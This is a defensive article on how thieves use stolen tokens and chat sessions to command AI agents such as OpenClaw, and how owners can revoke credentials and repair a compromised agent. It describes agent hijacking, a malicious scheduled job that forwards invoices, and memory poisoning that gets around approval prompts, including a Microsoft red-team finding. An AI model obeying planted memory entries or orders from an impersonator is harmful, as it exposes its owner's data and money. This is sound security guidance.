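The first thief has copied a token and uses it on his own computer. Kodathala has the better argument in this case. A stolen Slack session or gateway token can be enough to command an OpenClaw agent, but neither would let the thief sign a message for aiAuthZ. Tying the session to a key would also stop him, though, and wouldn't require a signature on each message. OpenClaw's main connection already requires a remote device to sign a nonce with the device's own key. Signing every frame on that connection would add little, because a thief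 can't easily insert messages into an encrypted connection that someone else has opened.

The second attacker has also copied the key file. He can sign as many messages as he likes, so signatures don't stop him. OpenClaw would accept him as the owner's device. The infostealer in the Hudson Rock case would probably have taken an aiAuthZ key too, if the owner had kept one in the same folder. A key in a security chip would have stayed on the computer.

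The third attacker runs malware on the owner's machine. He doesn't need to copy a key, because he can type into her chat page or ask her signing program to sign for him. A signature on every message would make his orders look more trustworthy. The remaining restrictions on him are a policy on a machine he doesn't control and an approval on a device he hasn't infected.

The table gives the expected result for each design, assuming the software works as intended. Each row applies only to the credential or action in its second column. For example, a thief with the owner's Slack session could still command an agent whose mail token uses DPoP.

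| Design | What it protects | Thief with a copied token elsewhere | Thief who also has the key file | Thief with malware on the owner's machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bearer token | Nothing once copied | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| DPoP or mutual TLS, with the key in a file | The agent's tokens for services such as mail | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds if the agent runs there |
| Device-bound session, with the key in a chip | The owner's web login | Succeeds until the cookie expires | There is no key file to copy | Succeeds while the malware is running |
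| aiAuthZ | Orders to the agent | Fails | Succeeds within the policy | Succeeds within the policy if he can use the signing program |
| Agent Authenticator | The agent's access to services | Fails | There is no key file to copy | Can't sign directly, but may be able to command the agent within its mandate |
| Narrow authority, set on another machine | Everything outside the agent's permissions | Limited | Limited | Limited |
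| Approval in the same chat | Nothing if he holds the chat session | He approves it himself | He approves it himself | He approves it himself |
| Approval with a passkey on another device | The actions that need approval | Fails if the owner declines | Fails if the owner declines | Fails if the owner declines |

Signing each message still has one advantage over a protected login, because the server's log links every tool call to a particular message and the key that signed it. This helps an investigator find the command that caused the damage. But aiAuthZ's server holds the same secret key as the user, so it could have created the signature itself. Kodathala notes that the log can't prove to an outsider that the user sent the message. A private key that only the user holds would provide stronger evidence, though it still couldn't show whether she or someone using her computer had asked for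 the invoices.

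## Finding a leaked token, revoking it and repairing the agent

Many agents still use tokens that work for anyone who copies them, and a lot of these tokens are in public code. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28,649,024 new secrets in code that developers published on GitHub in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, also counts 1,275,105 leaked credentials for AI services, up 81%.

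Many leaked secrets keep working for years. GitGuardian retested a set of credentials that had worked in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and over 64% in January 2026, so only about one in twelve of the working credentials stopped working during that year. If that rate continued, half of those still working in January 2026 would still work in 2033.

GitGuardian's headline claim that 64% of the secrets leaked in 2022 still work is too broad. The sample left out any secret that its owner had revoked before the first test, so the share of all leaked secrets that still work must be lower. The sample also mixes every kind of secret, and the rate for Telegram bot tokens alone could be quite different.

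GitGuardian also found 24,008 different secrets in public configuration files for the Model Context Protocol and confirmed that 2,117 of them (9%) worked. The others may still work, because a scanner can't test every secret. For example, it may find an OpenClaw gateway token but not which computer the token opens. GitGuardian warns that a company that prioritizes only confirmed secrets will overlook 46% of the critical ones.

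Counts from infostealer data are patchier. The set that Okta examined in August 2026 held 1,843 unexpired login tokens, but services may have revoked some of them early, so at most 1,843 still worked.

### Scanners and thieves search the same code

GitHub works with companies that issue tokens to revoke leaked ones automatically:

1. The issuer tells GitHub what its tokens look like, such as a fixed prefix followed by 40 characters.
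2. GitHub compares new public code with these patterns.
3. When it finds a match, it sends the token to the issuer.
4. The issuer checks the token and can revoke it, replace it or warn the owner.

GitHub can also stop a developer from publishing a recognisable secret. Deleting a secret after publication doesn't make it safe, because it stays in the project's history and in any copies other people have made.

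Automatic revocation needs an issuer that can recognise the token and cancel it. An OpenClaw gateway token belongs to one person's gateway, so no company can revoke it for them. Pattern matching is poor at finding secrets in ordinary prose, such as a password typed into Slack. *Introducing Secret Finder* (Chen, 2026) describes a tool that Microsoft sells for this problem. The tool uses AI to look for credentials in emails, chat logs, documents and screenshots, with separate stages for finding a possible secret, verifying it and judging its context.

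Thieves can search public code too. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (5 November 2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX, the AI testing tool from the WorkOS case, to search GitHub for OAuth application secrets. An application secret is a program's password, such as the one a Teams bot exchanges for access tokens.

The attackers' own AI agents then used the stolen applications inside the victims' organisations. Jones (2026) reports in *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* that the sign-ins began on 28 October and came from a single network address. In one case, the attackers took credentials from Azure Key Vault (Microsoft's storage service for secrets), copied data from other storage and used the victim's Azure AI services. A company in that position has to replace everything in the vault as well as the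 secret that leaked.

Three weeks later, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) named six groups that had abused the tool, including Salt Typhoon and Onyx Sleet. It describes the groups as using ARTEX to speed up work they already did, such as attacks on credentials. Leaked secrets were already dangerous, but their owners may now have less time to revoke them. Researchers could measure how much less by publishing decoy secrets and timing the first attempt to use each one.

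#### Watching the markets

GitHub can't see the tokens that an infostealer takes from a laptop. Security companies such as Hudson Rock collect infostealer data and sell warnings to organisations whose accounts appear in it. These warnings come only after the theft, and someone who runs an agent at home may not subscribe to them.

Markets for AI access are harder to use as a warning that a token has leaked. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes a service called Poison Claude, which passes its customers' prompts to Anthropic and returns the answers. A configuration mistake revealed that it had nearly 900 active users, but that figure counts buyers, not stolen accounts. Another reseller claims to use free credits meant for start-ups, which criminals can obtain by registering fake companies. Even an investigator who bought access from such a service might not learn whose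 account it used.

### Why a password change may leave the thief logged in

Someone who suspects a theft will probably change her password first. But many services don't cancel old sessions when the password changes.

Microsoft described a phishing campaign against energy companies in which the attackers captured sessions through a fake login page. It advises victims to revoke their session cookies as well as reset their passwords. An attacker may also have added a way to log in again, such as a one-time code sent to his own phone, so Microsoft advises victims to remove any such changes and delete the mail rules the attacker made to hide his activity.

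A password change has even less effect on an application's token. The thief in the Vercel breach had an OAuth token for an AI tool that an employee had connected to the company's Google Workspace. According to Pellera's *Threat Intel Report 2026 May* (2026), the token gave the thief access for two months, and neither password resets nor multi-factor authentication made any difference. Vercel needed to revoke the tool's permission.

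The same problem can occur when someone logs in to one company's product with another company's account. In *Google Account session persists even after revoking all active sessions*, a user of the AI coding tool Cursor reports ending every Google session and finding that Cursor still worked. Cursor had presumably created its own session after the Google login. In *Unable to Remotely Sign Out All Antigravity Sessions*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity reports changing the password and withdrawing the tool's access to the Google account, but finding no way to end all its existing sessions. These are individual user reports, not tests, but they fit how such logins usually work.

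### How an access token outlives its refresh token

A thief may keep some access for a while even after the owner revokes the right credential. Many access tokens are self-contained, meaning that they hold the user's identity, the permissions granted and an expiry time, all signed by the issuer. A mail service can check the signature without contacting the issuer about each request, so it receives no notice of the revocation. Revoking the refresh token prevents the thief from getting new access tokens, but the one he already has works until it expires.

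In an invented example, an infostealer on the owner's laptop has copied her Slack session and the refresh token that her agent uses for her mail.

| Time | Event | What the thief can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The infostealer copies both credentials | Command the agent through Slack and read the mail directly |
| 09:30 | Writing as the owner, he has the agent create a job that sends him new invoices every day at 18:00 | Receive invoices without using either credential again |
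| 11:04 | He renews his access token, which lasts one hour | Read the mail directly until 12:04 |
| 11:05 | The owner revokes the refresh token | Use his current access token, but not renew it |
| 12:04 | The access token expires | Command the agent through Slack, but not read the mail directly |
| 14:00 | She ends her Slack sessions and reconnects the agent to her mail | Nothing directly |
| 18:00 | The job runs | Receive the day's invoices |

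The job might have failed between 11:05 and 14:00, because the agent had lost access to the mail. The owner gave the job a working token by reconnecting the agent. The job will run every day until someone deletes it.

Her timing at 11:05 was also unlucky. If the thief's previous access token ran out at 11:04 and she had revoked the refresh token at 11:03, he would have had one more minute instead of 59. But a thief can avoid depending on luck by renewing early. If access tokens last *L* minutes and he renews every *d* minutes, he has between *L* − *d* and *L* minutes left when she revokes the refresh token. If she does so at a random moment, the average is

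remaining access = *L* − *d*/2

With one-hour tokens, a thief who renews only when his token expires will have an average of 30 minutes of access left once he can no longer renew. A thief who renews every ten minutes will have an average of 55 minutes left. Five-minute tokens would leave him at most five minutes, but the agent would have to renew its own token twelve times as often.

The mail service could instead check every token with the issuer, but services that do this often store the answer for a short time to avoid delays. Red Hat's *Understanding token invalidation delay after logout in OpenShift* says that on OpenShift, a platform for running software, stored answers usually keep a token working for between a few seconds and two minutes after the user logs out.

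#### Telling other services about a revocation

The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), a standard from the OpenID Foundation, lets companies tell each other when something about a session changes. For example, an identity provider can send a signed notice to the services that rely on it when it revokes a session, when a user's credentials change or when a device no longer meets the company's security rules. Each service decides how to respond.

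In the example, the identity provider could have notified the mail service at 11:05. The mail service could then have refused the thief's access token within moments, even though the token's signature was valid and it wouldn't expire for another 59 minutes. This would work only if both companies supported the standard and the mail service checked incoming tokens against the notices it had received. The notice wouldn't delete the scheduled job.

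Microsoft uses the same idea in its identity service, Entra. Everywan, a company that has written about the feature, lists the five events that end access early:

- An administrator disables or deletes the account.
- Someone changes or resets the password.
- Someone turns on multi-factor authentication for the user.
- An administrator revokes all the user's refresh tokens.
- Microsoft's software rates the user as high risk.

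A password change can therefore remove a thief from services that respond to these events, though it wouldn't cancel an application secret. Everywan points out that the infection of a computer isn't one of these events. If the company's security software finds an infostealer on the owner's laptop, the discovery ends her sessions only if it raises her risk rating or an administrator acts on it. A CAEP notice about the device could also alert other services, if the company's software had recognised the malware.

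### Do Claude tokens survive "log out all sessions"?

On 17 April 2026, someone bought $341.12 worth of Claude gift subscriptions through another user's account. In cyborghound's post *Session Hijacked, Bank Account Drained*, the victim says they signed out of every Claude session that night, but this didn't work because of a bug that leaves tokens valid. The post cites issue #43801 on Anthropic's GitHub page, where, according to cyborghound, a user found that tokens still worked three to four days after the user had logged out of all sessions and restarted the machine.

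The post treats the issue as Anthropic's own confirmation of a bug, but anyone can open one. The purchases also happened almost five hours before cyborghound signed out, and the post doesn't report any misuse afterwards. The post therefore shows that somebody used the account, but it doesn't show that his token still worked after he signed out.

A less surprising explanation is that the logout button doesn't cover every kind of token. According to Anthropic's *How do I log out of all active sessions?*, the button signs the user out of web browsers, mobile devices and desktop apps. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has separate tokens, which users remove one at a time on another settings page. If the token in issue #43801 was one of these, it may have survived because the user hadn't removed it there. Users could still wrongly assume that "all sessions" includes the coding agent.

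The permission for Claude's browser extension may not appear in either list. Aident AI's *Claude for Chrome Still Logged In After Logout?* cites another issue, #82074, in which the extension reportedly stayed signed in after an account-wide logout. Aident, which sells a way to manage agents' connections to other services, describes the issue as unresolved and advises users to disable the extension and ask Anthropic to revoke its tokens.

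Anthropic's servers do reject some revoked tokens. *`OAuth session expired and could not be refreshed` が出るときにまず確認したいこと* (claudehowto, 2026) quotes an error message from a later issue that a Claude Code access token "has been revoked". The message doesn't show what revoked the token, so it neither confirms nor refutes the report in #43801. Someone could easily test the report directly by logging in to a test account through the website, the apps, Claude Code and the extension, using each logout control in turn, and recording which logins still worked an hour, a day and a week later.

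Cyborghound says the only reliable way to cancel Claude's tokens is to remove Claude's access in the user's Google account. This advice is doubtful, because that setting controls the link to Google, while Anthropic issues the Claude tokens. Aident warns that securing the login provider doesn't prove that existing Claude tokens have stopped working, and the Cursor report describes a similar failure.

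An owner whose laptop was infected should use both of Anthropic's controls and check the extension separately. A web session expires 28 days after its last use, so a thief might be able to keep using a copied one for months. She can also look for the thief in a list of sessions that shows each one's device, approximate location and last update, according to Anthropic's *Managing your active sessions*.

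An infostealer could take the Claude Code token along with the browser's cookies. Expert Insights' *Disputed Research Suggests Claude Code CLI Leaks Credentials On macOS* (2026) reports a finding by Silverfort, an identity security company, that any program running under a Mac user's account can read Claude Code's refresh token without a password prompt. Whoever has that token can get new access tokens until someone revokes it. Anthropic replied that such programs already have the user's full trust and closed the report after 19 minutes, although it plans to tighten access to the token. Anthropic is right that malware that stays on the machine could get around a prompt, but a prompt could stop an infostealer that runs only once.

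### The order of containment

A thief can quickly make his access permanent. The Hacker News' *Microsoft 365 Token-Replay Attacks Compromise 97 Accounts at 79 Organizations* (2026) describes a campaign that the security company Huntress tracked from July to September. In one case, the attackers added their own authenticator app less than 51 minutes after hijacking the session. In at least 19 organisations, they removed the victim's login methods and added a new one within three hours of first signing in.

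Victims can take much longer to respond. Cyborghound discovered the purchases 97 minutes after the first one, but collected billing records and logs before signing out of the sessions another three hours later. The sign-outs and other repairs then took 27 minutes. We can't tell from one case how quickly victims usually respond, but finishing an investigation before cutting off the thief gives the thief more time to use the stolen sessions.

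An owner who suspects that someone has commanded her agent could work in this order:

1. **Stop the agent's tools.** The thief can then give no more orders through it, and scheduled jobs can't run. This takes a moment and destroys little evidence.
2. **Copy the logs.** She should save the gateway's logs, conversations, settings and list of jobs somewhere the agent can't write to. LiteLLM's attacker deleted records, and her own repairs will change others. The copy may contain working tokens, so she should protect it.
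3. **Take the infected device out of use.** If she logs in again on the same laptop, the malware can copy the new session. Cleaning the laptop may take days, but she can disconnect it and continue on a clean device straight away.
4. **Close the thief's logins.** She should change her password, remove any authenticators and devices she doesn't recognise, and then end every session. If she ended the sessions first, he might log in again with an authenticator he had added.
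5. **Replace the bot token, gateway token and signing secret.** Until she does, he may still be able to impersonate the agent, command it or forge messages from the platform.
6. **Replace every credential the agent could read.** These include its model API key, its tokens for mail and other services, and passwords in its files, memory or old chats.

The owner should replace the agent's own credentials last, because a thief who can still command the agent could ask it for the new ones. But she can revoke the old ones earlier. If the agent held a powerful GitHub token, she should revoke it at once and create a new one only when the agent is clean. She should do the same with any credential whose use by a stranger appears in the logs.

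The list may grow as she works through it. If the agent could open a password manager or a vault like those in Microsoft's November report, she also has to replace the credentials stored there, then check whether any of them opened another store.

OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* also starts by stopping the gateway. It then advises owners to make the gateway accept connections only from its own machine, turn off risky direct messages and remove any allowlist entry that admits everyone. Next, owners replace credentials, starting with the gateway token or password, and then run an audit and collect evidence. Copying the logs earlier seems safer and takes only a few minutes once the gateway has stopped.

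OpenClaw also warns that a new gateway token doesn't always take effect immediately. The owner must restart the gateway if the password comes from an environment variable or if she has changed the authentication method. Otherwise the gateway could keep accepting the old credential. She can check by trying to connect with the old credential, which should fail.

Microsoft's advice for the phishing campaign starts instead with the owner's account and covers her password, cookies, authenticators and mail rules. If her agent takes commands through chat, she needs to repair both the gateway and her account, because the thief can write to a repaired gateway again from her Slack account, and securing that account does not stop his scheduled job.

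The infected laptop is easy to overlook in both cases. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Warns Infostealer Malware Is Stealing Claude Sessions, Risking Unauthorized Account Access* recommends changing passwords from a secure device.

### What the thief may have left behind

Before restarting the agent, the owner should look for anything in it that could give the thief access or influence without a stolen credential.

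| What to inspect | Why new credentials don't remove it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled jobs | They run with whatever credentials the agent has at the time | Delete every job she can't explain, and check where the others send their results |
| Memory and standing instructions | The model reads them before later requests | Restore a copy from before the theft |
| Allowlist | The thief may have added an account of his own | Compare every permanent identifier with a known person or bot |
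| Paired devices | A device has its own key | Remove them all, then pair her own again |
| Stored approvals | A saved rule can permit a command without a new prompt | Delete them and approve commands again as the need arises |
| Plugins and skills | They can contain code or instructions | Reinstall the ones she needs from their original source |

Memory is the hardest of these to check, because a harmful entry can look like an ordinary preference. In the invoice example, the thief might have told the agent to remember that "the accountant's new address is already approved". Microsoft reports that its red team, which tests the company's systems by attacking them, saw a policy stored in an agent's memory bypass approval prompts. The testers put text where the agent would read and remember it, most commonly in email. A thief with the owner's Slack session wouldn't need to plant text, because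 he could ask the agent directly to remember something.

Restoring a copy from 08:00 that day would remove whatever he added after 09:00, along with anything legitimate the agent learned after 08:00. The owner can add the legitimate items back by hand. If she doesn't know when the theft happened, she could compare several older copies and look for the first unexplained change. Asking the agent whether its memory is sound isn't a good test, because the model would use that same memory to answer.

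OpenClaw's command for auditing a gateway's security settings can help find a gateway that is open to the network or an allowlist that admits everyone. It probably can't identify an ordinary-looking entry as the thief's, because only the owner knows whom she meant to allow. She should also check where every job sends its output. By default, an OpenClaw agent with access to the messaging tool can send messages across chat apps, so a job that the thief created through Slack could send her invoices to him on Telegram.

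Some of what the thief left may be outside the agent. The attackers that Huntress tracked registered at least 48 fake computers in victims' Microsoft directories, and each one stays there until someone deletes it. Like Storm-2755, they also used mail rules to hide messages about pay, and gave the rules names such as "." and "s". A rule like this could hide a warning sent by the owner's accountant, or a reply to something the agent sent on the thief's orders. The owner should check her mail rules, the applications connected to her accounts, and any new keys on her servers and code repositories.

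If the logs show shell commands that the owner can't explain, checking the settings one by one isn't enough, because the thief could have used those commands to install a program unconnected to the agent. She should then set up the agent on a machine with a freshly installed operating system and copy across only files she has read. She should do the same if the logs have gaps, since the thief may have deleted the entries that would have shown her where to look.

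She can then reconnect services one at a time, starting with read-only access to the invoice folder. Before she reconnects anything that can send mail or money, it would be useful to leave the agent running for a day without giving it orders. Any tool call that day must come from a job, a connected program or someone else, and she can trace it before it does much harm.
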